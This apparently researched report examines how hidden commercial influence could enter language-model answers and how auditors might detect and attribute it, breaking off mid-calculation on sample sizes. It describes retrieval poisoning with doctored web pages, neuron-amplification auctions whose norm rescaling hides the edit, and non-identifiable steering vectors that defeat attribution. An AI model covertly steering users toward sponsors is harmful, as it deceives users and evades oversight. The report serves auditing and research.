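# Detecting and attributing hidden commercial influence inside language models

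## Commercial influence on a chatbot's answers, and where in a model it could show

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many people now ask these chatbots what to buy. Suppose a traveller asks one for a quiet hotel in Lisbon for under €150 a night. The chatbot compares four hotels sensibly and recommends the Alder, which belongs to an (invented) hotel chain. Nothing in the answer looks like an advertisement, so the traveller cannot tell whether the chatbot chose the Alder because it suits the request or because the chain pays for every mention. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) raises this doubt about airlines and hotel chains.

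Researchers who study hidden commercial influence ask whether anyone could detect it in a model's answers or in the numbers inside the model, and then trace it to whoever put it there.

### Influence as a difference between two probabilities

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as a causal effect. It is a shift in what a model produces that serves an identifiable commercial interest, measured against what the model would have produced had nobody intervened. In symbols:

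P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

P is the probability that the model recommends the promoted product x, here the Alder, or that the user chooses it. The upright bar means "given". u is the user's preferences (quiet, under €150), and c is the context (the question and the conversation around it). π is the intervention, for instance a hidden instruction to favour the chain, and ∅ means no intervention.

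The do(…) notation comes from causal inference. It marks a condition that an experimenter sets, rather than one that an observer finds. If hotels that advertise appear more often in a chatbot's answers, the reason may just be that good hotels have more money for advertising. The formula rules out that explanation because both terms concern the same hotel, traveller and question, and differ only in whether the intervention is applied.

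Suppose an auditor can switch the instruction on and off, and asks the model the traveller's question 1,000 times each way, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and the answers vary. The model recommends the Alder 120 times without the instruction and 300 times with it, so the influence is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points. For another traveller, who wants a bed beside the airport before a dawn flight, the same instruction raises the share of answers recommending the Alder only from 0.02 to 0.03. An audit that averaged over all travel questions could easily miss an effect that is large for one kind.

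If the instruction never discourages the model from recommending the Alder, then about 120 of the 300 recommendations would have appeared without it, and the instruction caused the other 180 or so. The two groups may read exactly alike, so a traveller with one of the 300 answers can't tell which group it came from.

The subtraction measures the size of a shift but not whose interest it serves, which the definition also requires. The no-intervention baseline also need not be neutral. A model may already favour large chains because they appear often in its training text, and the 0.12 includes that lean. Qiu and Mei list a stable baseline as an open problem, since a model's answers vary by chance and with small changes in a question's wording.

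### Three origins and four tiers

An 18-point shift could have any of three origins in Qiu and Mei's scheme. With paid advertising, an outside company such as the hotel chain pays the chatbot's operator. With self-preferencing, the operator favours its own products without any outside payment, perhaps by sending travellers to a booking site it owns. With third-party manipulation, somebody steers the model without the operator's cooperation. For example, the Alder's marketing agency might write a web page designed to sway any chatbot that reads it. Nestaas and colleagues tested this last kind in a 2024 experiment that Qiu and Mei cite. Their doctored web content made a target product 2.5 times as likely to come up in Bing's camera recommendations.

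Paid advertising calls for disclosure, self-preferencing for competition law, and manipulation for better platform security. A regulator who knows only the size of the shift cannot yet tell which of these remedies applies.

Qiu and Mei also sort influence into four tiers by what the intervention acts on. The first is the product mention, in which the answer names "Alder" instead of another hotel. This tier is the easiest to observe because an auditor can search the answers for the name and count it. Users, however, often fail to notice advertisements within the text, and they never see the hotel that "Alder" replaced.

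Framing, the second tier, works through the category to which a product belongs. If X stands for a category or a storyline, the chance of a recommendation splits into two factors:

P(x | u, c) = Σ P(x | X, u, c) · P(X | u, c), summed over the possible X

Suppose the Alder is a large spa hotel. The model focuses on spa hotels in 20% of its answers and recommends the Alder in 40% of those. In the other 80% it focuses on guesthouses and recommends the Alder 5% of the time. The Alder's overall rate is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.12, the same baseline as before. If a sponsor then pays for more talk of how welcome a pool is after a long flight, and the share of answers about spa hotels rises to 60%, the Alder's rate becomes 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.26. The Alder gains 14 percentage points, although the model chooses among hotels within each category just as it did before. Searching for the brand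 name will not find the sponsored sentences, because they do not contain it, and nothing in an answer shows that a guesthouse was left out, so the auditor has to know how often the model would have talked about spas without the sponsorship.

In the third tier, redirection, the intervention changes what happens next. For example, after giving a balanced list of hotels, the assistant offers to check prices on one booking service. Every sentence may be true, and the effect appears only later, as a booking, so the auditor must estimate what the traveller would have done without the offer. A helpful assistant with no sponsor might also have made the same offer. Qiu and Mei list sponsored follow-up questions from Perplexity, an AI search company, as one of the few deployed examples. The company has reportedly phased them out.

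In the fourth tier, the assistant shapes the user's preferences, so u itself changes. For example, over a year of trips an assistant might keep treating loyalty points as a sign of a sensible booking, until the traveller starts asking for them. By then the traveller sincerely wants a chain hotel, and recommending one is good service. No single conversation contains the influence, so an audit would have to follow people for months and separate the assistant's effect from that of all the other advertising they saw.

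The tiers are only loosely ordered. Qiu and Mei note that a branded object in a generated picture can be harder to spot than a slanted paragraph, and that one answer can involve several tiers. They also say most of the evidence above the first tier is closer to demonstrations of feasibility than to mature deployments.

### What the main assistants do about advertising

Labelled advertising in chatbots became a large business during 2026. OpenAI began a US test in ChatGPT on 9 February, for adults on its Free plan and its cheap Go plan. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI commits to "answer independence", saying that ads do not influence the answers and that each ad is labelled as sponsored and visually separate. The conversation does influence the ads, because the system chooses them using its topic and, where settings allow, past chats and past reactions to ads.

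OpenAI's advertising business had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue by 31 August, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That announcement repeats the commitment and says the company will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers. By 21 October, the business covered 89 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

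OpenAI has moved ads closer to the conversation. In September it started testing Sponsored Agents, chatbots that speak for a business and that users can open by clicking an ad. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, quotes the company's assurance that these conversations are labeled and "distinct from ChatGPT's independent answers". *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in October the company added picture ads, which appear while ChatGPT generates an image and are also labeled and separate from the image itself. Some of the surrounding rules have been less stable than the promise about answers. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the advertising rules between March and August.

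Google has gone furthest in its search products. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in October Google extended ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, to ten more countries and added them to follow-up questions in the United States, promising clear labels. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*, found four sponsored placements in a single AI Mode answer in November. In January Google said it had no current plans for ads in the separate Gemini app, Fortune (2026) reported. Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, noticed that by December Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, was advertising a job whose description points to ads in the app based on users' conversations.

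The table below sets these positions beside those that Qiu and Mei took from official documentation for the other large assistants.

| Assistant | Commercial content | Company's stated position | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads on the Free and Go plans; Sponsored Agents in testing | Ads do not influence answers | October 2026 |
| Google AI Mode | Sponsored listings alongside AI results, including follow-up questions in the US | Clear labels separate ads from other recommendations | October 2026 |
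| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and, in some markets, within the AI summary | Ads come from Google's existing auction systems | May 2026 |
| Gemini app | No documented ads in May; a job listing for ad development by December | No current plans for ads, as stated in January | December 2026 |
| Microsoft Copilot | An ad block below the answer, with an "ad voice" that explains its link to the conversation | Ads stay separate from the answer | May 2026 |
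| Meta AI | Shopping help; chats may inform ads on Meta's other apps | No disclosure of paid placement in chats | May 2026 |
| Perplexity | Product cards and direct purchase | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products | May 2026 |
| Claude | None | No sponsored links, advertiser influence or unsolicited product placements | May 2026 |

In May 2026, Qiu and Mei found that the major documented systems kept labelled ads separate from the answer, and they knew of no production system that disclosed an open auction for sponsored content inside the generated text. Nothing the companies have announced since then changes this. As of early December, nobody has documented hidden paid steering of a chatbot's answers in practice, though researchers study it as a possibility.

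That conclusion rests mostly on companies' descriptions of themselves. Outside auditors have begun to study the visible ads. Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa set up 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts and collected 3,602 ads. Their central finding, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, was that accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads. This finding concerns who sees the ads, and testing whether answers are independent of them would require the comparison in Qiu and Mei's formula. An outsider can partly make that comparison because OpenAI lets Free users opt out of ads in return for fewer messages, so an auditor could put the same question to accounts with and without ads. But this would detect only influence that opting out removes.

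A promise to carry no ads has a limit as well. It binds the operator, and third-party manipulation needs no help from the operator.

### How an answer comes about, and the ways in

Before a model writes anything, software assembles the text it will work from. This text usually begins with a system prompt, standing instructions from the operator that users normally do not see. The conversation follows, perhaps with notes saved from earlier sessions. Many assistants also add documents retrieved from the web or a database, or results from tools, which are outside services such as a hotel search.

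The model splits all this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds its result back:

new vector = old vector + the layer's contribution

Engineers call this running vector the residual stream. Layers share information through it. For example, one layer might add the information that the text is about hotels, and a later layer can use it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token it could write next. A sampling step picks one, the software appends it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token.

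A language model uses two kinds of numbers to produce an answer, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every user. The model computes the activations inside its layers as it processes a text, so they differ from one conversation to the next.

A commercial interest can enter at six points on this path.

| Route | In the hotel case | What changes first |
|---|---|---|
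| System prompt | The operator adds "favour Alder hotels where suitable" | The text that the model processes |
| Retrieved text | A page praising the Alder ranks first among the documents | The text that the model processes |
| Tools | The assistant searches only a service that lists the Alder | The options that reach the model |
| Activation edits | Software adds a "favour the Alder" vector during the computation | The activations |
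| Token probabilities | Software raises the odds of the word "Alder" after the last layer | The choice of the next token |
| Training | The developer trains the model on examples that favour the Alder | The weights |

Qiu and Mei examine the routes that involve text and tools. For retrieval, they imagine an ad system like a search engine's, where a document's rank depends partly on a bid. The model then uses the biased selection as it would any other, and its answer looks organic. Detecting the bias requires inspecting the index or the ranking scores, which outsiders can rarely do. Saved notes work like retrieved text but last longer, because a brand association that enters an assistant's memory can influence every later session at no further cost.

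Commercial influence over which tool an assistant uses can remove a competitor from its answers entirely. Suppose the Alder appears only on booking service A, a rival appears only on service B, and the assistant uses A for 48% of such questions. If it recommends the Alder in a quarter of the cases where it uses A, the Alder's overall chance is 0.48 × 0.25 = 0.12. If a payment makes the assistant always use A, the Alder's chance rises to 0.25 and the rival's falls to zero. Qiu and Mei call this total foreclosure, and contrast it with biased search rankings, where a demoted competitor remains on the page. The effect compounds in a task with many steps, because the output of one tool becomes the input of the next.

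Economists have designed auctions that let advertisers influence a model's token probabilities. In a design that Duetting and colleagues published in 2024, which Qiu and Mei cite, the system combines the probabilities that different advertisers' models would give to the next token. In an invented example, the ordinary model gives "Alder" a probability of 0.12 at the decisive point in the sentence, and a version that writes on the chain's behalf gives it 0.90. With a weight of three quarters on the ordinary model and one quarter on the chain's version, the combined probability is 0.75 × 0.12 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.315. At that moment the ordinary model's activations are the same as they would have been without any payment, because the mixing happens after its last layer. Once "Alder" is in the text, the model continues much as it would have if it had picked the name by chance.

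Commercial influence introduced through training leaves no instruction in the prompt and requires no edit while the model runs. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how users could trust a model whose developer had trained or fine-tuned it for advertising revenue, but reports no case of this. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

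### Tools for looking inside

Interpretability is the study of what a model's weights and activations mean. Its smallest common unit of analysis is the neuron, a single number within a layer that changes with the input. Some researchers look for neurons tied to particular brands, and may do so by computing an attribution score, which measures how much one neuron contributes to a given output.

Concepts are often spread over many neurons, so researchers also work with directions, which are vectors in the space of activations along which a concept or behaviour varies. A simple way to find one is to record the activations for many texts that promote a hotel, here called the Alder, and many that do not, then average each group and subtract one average from the other. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. Let the "promotes the Alder" direction be v = (0.6, 0.8, 0),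 and let the activation at some token be h = (2, 1, 5). How far h lies along v is the sum of the products of their matching entries, 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2.

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by editing such vectors while the model runs. Adding three times v to h gives (3.8, 3.4, 5), which lies 5 units along the direction instead of 2. The prompt and the weights stay the same, but the later layers receive a different vector, and the answer may favour the Alder. Researchers use steering to test what a direction does. If moving the vector along a direction changes the answers as expected, that direction has some causal role in producing them. A company could use the same technique to sell influence over a chatbot's answers.

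A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the text or the model's behaviour from the activations. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability. If a probe uses v as its weights and −3 as its constant, the total for the original vector is 2 − 3 = −1, which gives a probability of 0.27 that the model is promoting the Alder. After the edit, the total is 2 and the probability is 0.88.

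A probe can appear to work and still detect the wrong thing, because it learns whatever separates its training examples. If those examples don't distinguish promoting the Alder from merely discussing it, the probe will also flag a traveller's question about where the Alder is. Even a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it when it writes.

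Probes have a further drawback for an auditor, who must know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts from the other end. It is a second, separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, which may have many thousands of entries:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … , with nearly all of the f's equal to zero

The d's are the dictionary's directions, and each f is how strongly its item is present. The network is trained to reproduce h as closely as possible, with a penalty for every item it uses, so it learns items that each account for a good deal. Researchers call these items features and usually label them afterwards by reading the texts that activate them most. One feature might respond to luxury hotels and another to sales language. The labels are interpretations, and the dictionary never captures all of h. Even so,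 an auditor can look through the active features without first having to guess the sponsor's name.

These tools need access that outsiders rarely have. In a black-box audit, the auditor sees only the system's inputs and outputs, while a white-box audit also includes activations or weights. An auditor who has a model's weights from before and after a round of training can try model diffing, which means comparing the two versions to find out what the training changed.

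### Finding a tilt and naming its source

Detection means establishing that something has shifted an answer or a model. The auditor with the 1,000 paired answers has done that for the Alder, and got the size of the effect into the bargain. Source attribution means establishing which component caused the shift and whose interest lay behind it. (The attribution score of a neuron, despite the name, does neither of these.)

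Finding which component was affected does not establish which party was responsible. The auditor may trace the Alder's 18 points to a retrieved web page and still have two possible explanations involving that same component. The chain may have paid the operator to rank the page first, which would be advertising, or the chain's agency may have doctored the page to deceive the ranking system, which would be manipulation with the operator as a victim. Qiu and Mei's "identification" requires proof that an intervention occurred and of which part of the process it affected. It does not require proof of who was responsible, and the evidence for that may be in a contract or a payment record.

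The auditor might use a sparse autoencoder and find that a feature for Alder hotels is strongly active while the model writes its recommendation. The cause could be a sentence in the system prompt, the doctored page, an edit to the activations, a round of fine-tuning, or the traveller's own mention of a pleasant stay at the Alder last spring.

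## The view that a brand's influence can be located inside the model

The best evidence that a brand's influence has an identifiable place in the network comes from a proposal to sell that influence. In *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions*, published in May, Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026) proposed that a chatbot's operator should auction off neurons. The operator would find the neurons that most favour each advertiser's brand name. The more the advertiser pays, the more of those neurons the operator would amplify while the model generates text, without changing the prompt or the weights.

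The paper designs a product and doesn't address auditing. But the product works only if a brand's influence sits in particular neurons that an engineer can find, count and amplify for one brand at a time. If an operator can do that to send a bill, perhaps an auditor can do it to catch the operator, but that is an inference and needs its own test.

### From a brand name to a list of neurons

These neurons belong to the model's feed-forward networks. Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network (FFN), which processes each token separately. The FFN expands the token's vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function, and combines the results into a vector that it adds to the residual stream. The numbers in the longer list are the FFN neurons.

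*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) introduced a way to score neurons by how much each one contributes to a model's probability for a single correct answer. Yun and colleagues adapt this method to brands. They start with cloze prompts, which are sentences that break off where the brand name should come. One prompt for the Hyatt chain is "When travelers want a dependable premium hotel brand, I usually recommend". They use several differently worded prompts for each brand because the score from any one prompt depends partly on its phrasing.

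For each prompt, every FFN neuron receives an attribution score. Models often split a name into several tokens (Qwen3, one of the models in the study, splits Hyatt into "Hy" and "att"), so the score adds up one contribution per token:

A = Σₜ hₜ · ∫₀¹ [∂ log P(yₜ; αhₜ) / ∂(αhₜ)] dα

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the name, P(yₜ) is its probability given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the name, and hₜ is the neuron's normal activation at that point. As α runs from 0 to 1, the neuron's activation αhₜ rises from zero to normal. The derivative in the brackets is the rate at which the log-probability rises as the activation grows, and the integral adds up these rates over the full range of α. Yun and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps.

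Since only this neuron changes during the climb, the total is the token's log-probability with the neuron working normally minus its log-probability with the neuron switched off. If the model splits the name of the invented Alder chain into "Al" and "der", an unusually influential neuron might raise the probability of "Al" from 0.08 to 0.12, which contributes ln(0.12/0.08) ≈ 0.405. It might also raise the probability of "der" after "Al" from 0.80 to 0.88, which contributes ln(0.88/0.80) ≈ 0.095. The neuron's score is the sum, 0.50. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the neuron makes the full name e^0.50 ≈ 1.65 times as likely.

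A high score doesn't yet make this the Alder's neuron, because it may help the model write the name of any hotel. The method therefore subtracts the scores of competitors, and does so twice. Suppose that, averaged over the cloze prompts, the neuron scores 0.50 for the Alder, 0.20 for the Birch, 0.10 for the Cedar and 0.30 for the Dogwood, all invented chains. The first subtraction happens in advance and removes the competitors' average:

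Alder: 0.50 − (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.30)/3 = 0.30

Birch: 0.20 − (0.50 + 0.10 + 0.30)/3 = −0.10

The second subtraction happens when an auction takes place, and concerns only the brands that are bidding. If the Alder faces the Birch, the method takes the Birch's adjusted score, ignores its sign, and subtracts it from the Alder's:

0.30 − |−0.10| = 0.20

With more than two bidders, the measure subtracts the average over the rivals. Ignoring the sign penalises a neuron as much for holding a rival back as for helping it. A neuron that scores 0.60 for all four chains starts with a higher score than this one but ends up with 0 after the subtraction.

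A neuron's final score depends on the other bidders. If the Alder were bidding against the Cedar, whose adjusted score is −0.23, the same neuron would get only 0.07 for the Alder, and other neurons might score higher.

### Turning the neurons up

The operator ranks the neurons for each bidder and takes the top k. Before the model chooses each token, software multiplies the activations of those neurons by a factor λ at the last token of the text so far. The payment therefore changes the computation inside the model, whereas in the token auction of Duetting and colleagues it acts only after the last layer.

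Amplifying several brands' neurons together can make the activations in a layer much larger, and the model may then write unstable or repetitive text. Yun and colleagues prevent this by scaling all the layer's activations down until their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) returns to its original value. As a result, checking the norm alone would not reveal the amplification. Suppose a layer had just two neurons, with activations (3, 4) and a norm of 5, and the first neuron was the Alder's. Doubling its activation gives (6, 4), with a norm of about 7.2. Multiplying both numbers by 5/7.2 restores the norm and leaves roughly (4.2, 2.8). The Alder's neuron ends up at about 1.4 times its original value instead of twice, and the other neuron, which no one paid to amplify, loses about 30%. The loss is smaller when the amplified neurons make up a small part of the layer's activity.

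The auction sells k, the number of amplified neurons, from a menu. Each option has a price p, and the advertiser picks the one with the largest value of

v · C(k) − p

where v is what a click is worth to the advertiser and C(k) is the estimated click rate. The prices depend on the rivals' bids and not on the advertiser's own, so an advertiser gains nothing by misstating v. The operator trains a small neural network to set prices that bring in revenue without spoiling the answers too much, and it decides how heavily answer quality counts. In simulations, giving quality more weight made the answers better for users and reduced the operator's revenue. No real advertisers or clicks were involved: a computer drew the values of v at random, and a language model acting as judge estimated how willing a user would be to click.

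In the example menu, the Red Cross and UNICEF bid, and the user wants to donate somewhere credible after watching news coverage of a humanitarian crisis. With UNICEF's setting fixed, the Red Cross can pay nothing and get no neurons, or buy 200 for 0.372 or 700 for 0.4191, on a scale where a click is worth at most 1. With no neurons, the answer mentions the Red Cross briefly. With 200, it includes more about the organisation and gives its official web address. With 700, the Red Cross appears much earlier in the answer.

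On average, changing one of the first 200 neurons had about twenty times the effect of changing one of the next 500. The number of neurons changed, k, is therefore something like a dose. It measures how strongly the operator intervened, but an auditor has to measure the effect on the answer separately.

### What the experiments found

Yun and colleagues tested the method on three small open models, Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-8B and Llama-3-8B, which have roughly 4 to 8 billion weights. They tried 100 pairs of brands on each model, asking three questions per pair that suited both brands, and varied the number of neurons amplified for each brand from 0 to 800 in steps of 100. On Qwen3-4B they also tried 20 groups of three brands, amplifying up to 600 neurons per brand. The more of a brand's neurons they amplified, the more often its name appeared in the answers. Amplifying rivals' neurons also had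 some effect, but a smaller one.

The usable range of λ is narrow. In a test with 30 pairs on Qwen3-4B, values of 1.5 or less had only a weak effect, while at 3 the model often just repeated the brand names. The other experiments all used λ = 2.

The collapse also exposes a weakness in the measure of success. Yun and colleagues first used their language-model judge to score the advertising, then switched to counting brand mentions, which cost less and gave a similar but smoother pattern. At λ = 3 the mention count rose sharply, and by this measure a broken answer that repeatedly names "Alder" scores higher than a persuasive one that names it once. The published charts also rescale each brand's results so that the largest increase equals 1. They show that mentions rise with k, but not whether a typical brand went from one mention to two or from one to ten.

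The experiments also lack two controls. One would amplify an equal number of randomly chosen neurons to check that the ranking matters. The other would switch off the Alder's neurons to see whether the model stops mentioning the Alder. Without this second control, the experiments show that amplifying these neurons can promote a brand, but not that the model's ordinary preference for the brand depends on them.

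Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give better evidence that a few neurons can account for a behaviour. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between "are" and "is" after "the parents" or "the parent". When they left about 200 chosen FFN neurons intact and replaced all the others with their average activations, the model kept the behaviour almost perfectly. When they averaged out the chosen neurons instead, the behaviour nearly vanished. They also found small groups of neurons that mapped a city to its state on the way to naming the state's capital, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

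This evidence supports the view that a behaviour can be located in particular neurons. But recommending a hotel is a much less constrained task than choosing between two verb forms, and nobody has yet run the same two-way test on brands.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that editing the knowledge neurons identified by the scores is often too weak to overturn the model's prediction, and that the patterns these neurons store reflect shallow cues, such as which words tend to occur together. The brand neurons may have the same problem, because the cloze prompts score a neuron by how much it helps the model write the brand's name, and a neuron could do that without playing any part in judging hotels. The output's collapse into strings of brand names at λ = 3 fits this reading rather well.

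Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance from causal role in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. If amplifying a neuron produces more mentions of the Alder, the neuron is causally relevant. Its role might be to complete the word "Alder", to represent large chain hotels, or to favour the Alder when the model compares options, any of which would increase the mentions. To tell these roles apart, a researcher has to find a case where their effects would differ. For instance, when the hotels are labelled only A and B, amplifying a neuron that favours the Alder should still change the model's comparison, while amplifying one that completes the name should not.

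### Nearly at right angles

To sell neurons to rival brands, the operator needs to promote one brand without affecting another. Yun and colleagues say that competing brands activate "approximately orthogonal subspaces", and they describe the result as near-perfect independence. Orthogonal means at right angles, and a subspace is everything reachable by combining a given set of directions. If the Alder's subspace is orthogonal to the Birch's, pushing the activations along any of the Alder's directions does not move them along any of the Birch's.

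The usual measure of the separation between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Yun and colleagues say they show the separation theoretically and empirically, but their paper contains no proof of it and reports no cosines. Its evidence is counts of brand mentions.

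Measured cosines close to zero would not prove much by themselves either, because in a space with many dimensions almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a short derivation. Take a fixed vector of length 1 and turn the coordinate axes until it lies along the first one. Its cosine with a random vector of length 1 is then simply the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a typical size of

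1/√d

For d = 384 this is 0.051, and for d = 10,000 it is 0.01, which is about half a degree from a right angle. A simulation in *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) used random vectors with about as many dimensions as the activation vectors of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The 99.9% range for their cosines was only −0.036 to 0.036.

A cosine of 0.01 between the Alder's direction and the Birch's would not show that the model represents the two chains separately, because two random directions would give about the same number. Comparing the cosine with the random baseline would be informative, preferably for close rivals. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) points out that the baseline applies to vectors with an average of zero, so any component they all share has to be removed first. Vectors for two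 hotel chains probably share a component that marks both as hotels.

Directions that researchers extract from real models can be far from orthogonal. In *ORBIT* (2026), the steering directions for a casual and an empathetic tone have a cosine of 0.46, and those for a concise and an expert tone have a cosine of −0.45. Adding such vectors can exaggerate a trait or cancel it. Since directions for tones of voice overlap this much, directions for similar brands, such as two mid-priced hotel chains, probably do too.

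Some of the separation between the neuron lists comes from how the neurons were selected. The two subtractions are designed to remove neurons that matter to both brands, and if the Alder's list and the Birch's list have no neuron in common, they are exactly orthogonal as sets of coordinates, whatever the neurons do. That part of the separation would appear even in a model that treated the two chains as almost interchangeable.

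Neurons on separate lists can also have nearly the same effect, because each FFN neuron adds its own vector to the residual stream and different neurons' vectors can point in nearly the same direction. If a neuron on Alder's list adds (0.6, 0.8) and one on Birch's list adds (0.8, 0.6), the cosine between the two vectors is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

Zhou (2026), in *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*, makes the equivalent point about sparse autoencoders: two sets of dictionary features that share no members don't in general span orthogonal subspaces. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, found that features do not become more orthogonal unless the training rewards it, so an operator who wants near-orthogonal features may have to train for them. They added such a reward while fine-tuning a sparse autoencoder and then adapted the small model Gemma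 2 2B around it. Edits then had fewer side effects. When they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" in an arithmetic problem about letter-writing, the model wrote about Aquaman and still got the answer right.

Even perfect geometry would not make the brands fully independent, because they compete for the same place in a sentence and the rescaling step shrinks the Alder's activations whenever the operator amplifies the Birch's. Yun and colleagues call some interaction inevitable. Their mention counts support the weaker claim that a brand's own neurons affect its mentions more than its rivals' neurons do, which may well be enough for selling advertisements.

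### Features and steering vectors for sale

In their April paper, *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had suggested selling other internal parts of the model. Two of them also worked on the neuron auctions. The paper is mainly about how an operator should choose the strength of each advertiser's influence, but an appendix lists ways to exert it. An advertiser could pay to activate sparse-autoencoder features such as "luxury", or the operator could train an autoencoder with a feature for each advertiser. The operator could also give each advertiser a steering vector, applied at the strength the advertiser has bought, or a small set of extra weights, mixed into the model in proportion to payment.

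They illustrated the first idea by asking Gemma 2 9B to help plan a movie night for eight guests while turning up one feature for ice cream and another for lemon, in 20 combinations of strengths that included zero. Higher settings put more ice cream and lemon into the plan, and very high ones made it less coherent. With one prompt and one random seed, this is only a demonstration, but it shows the same limit as λ = 3.

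If a model's features were sold, a sponsor could buy the feature for "luxury" rather than one for a brand name. That would change how an answer is framed in a way that no list of brand neurons covers.

Liu and colleagues also suggest labelling answers as influenced by sponsors and disclosing which advertisers took part and at what strength. They concede that ordinary users would find steering through features harder to understand than steering through a prompt.

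### From billing to auditing

An operator that can price influence by the neuron can also log each sale. To bill the Red Cross for 200 neurons, the operator has to record who bought how many and for which answers. This record would provide full source attribution, because it identifies both the component and the payer. But it would be in the billing system rather than the network, so an auditor would depend on the operator to keep it honestly and hand it over. An operator that steers answers in secret has a strong incentive to falsify or withhold it.

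The auditor could also compute the attribution scores from the weights, without the operator's records. But the auction never changes the weights, so the scores are the same whether the Alder paid for a million answers or none, and every chain represented in the model has a top 200. The scores show where such an edit would act. To find out whether anyone made one, the auditor would still need the activations from when the model wrote the suspicious answer.

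The map may also differ from the operator's. The ranking depends on the cloze prompts, the comparison brands, the other bidders and the attribution method. For example, the Alder's neuron changed when the Cedar replaced the Birch. The brand scores use integrated gradients, which Arora and colleagues describe as noisy in deep models. They got smaller and more faithful sets of neurons from a newer method.

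A secretive operator does not have to use these neurons. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) shows that many different edits can produce practically the same behaviour. Its core argument is that if the third entry of a vector has no effect on the later layers, adding (1, 0, 0) and adding (1, 0, 5) lead to the same answer.

They also derived steering vectors for traits such as formality and sentiment in two ways, on a Llama and a Qwen model. The two vectors for a trait often pointed in quite different directions, with cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, yet the texts they produced scored about the same for the trait. Some of that agreement could be because neither vector had much effect. But the argument about ignored directions doesn't depend on this experiment, and it means that an auditor who sees answers shift towards the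 Alder can't work out which edit caused the shift.

Examining the brand neurons would also miss some kinds of influence, even with full access to the model. The experiments counted names, so they provide little evidence about framing, such as extra talk of pools and spas. They also didn't measure omission. The counts show that the Alder was named more often, but not which guesthouse it replaced.

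The evidence also comes from models of 4 to 8 billion parameters answering one question at a time. Today's leading chatbots run on much larger models and hold long conversations, which Yun and colleagues name as an open problem. Brands may be easier to separate in a larger model because it has more neurons, or a preference may spread over more of them, but nobody has published a measurement of this.

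For now, even the sellers rely on the model's answers to tell whether their edits worked. Yun and colleagues judged each change to the network's internals by counting brand names in the output, which anyone can do without access to the network's activations.

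## The view that comparing answers is enough

Commercial influence is a change in a model's answers, so an auditor can measure it from the answers alone. The auditor varies only the commercial factor and compares many answers under each condition. The Alder's rise from 12% to 30% counts as a shift whether the sponsorship works through the system prompt, a doctored web page, amplified neurons or a round of training. An auditor inspecting the model's internals would have to look in a different place for each.

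Comparing answers also leaves out internal changes that don't affect the user. If a feature for the Alder becomes more active but the model keeps recommending the same hotels in the same words, there is no commercial influence to find.

### How many answers the auditor needs

Two batches of answers will differ a little by chance even if nothing has influenced either. The auditor therefore has to decide how often to risk a false alarm and how often to risk missing a real shift. A common choice is a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. If there is no shift, the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time, counting apparent shifts in either direction. If there is a shift of the expected size, the test finds it 80% of the time. The number of answers needed in each condition is roughly

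n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two recommendation rates. The difference must reach 1.96 standard errors to count as significant, and the extra 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of doing so.

For a rise from 35% to 47.6%, which is what researchers found in a study of drug advertisements described below, the formula gives

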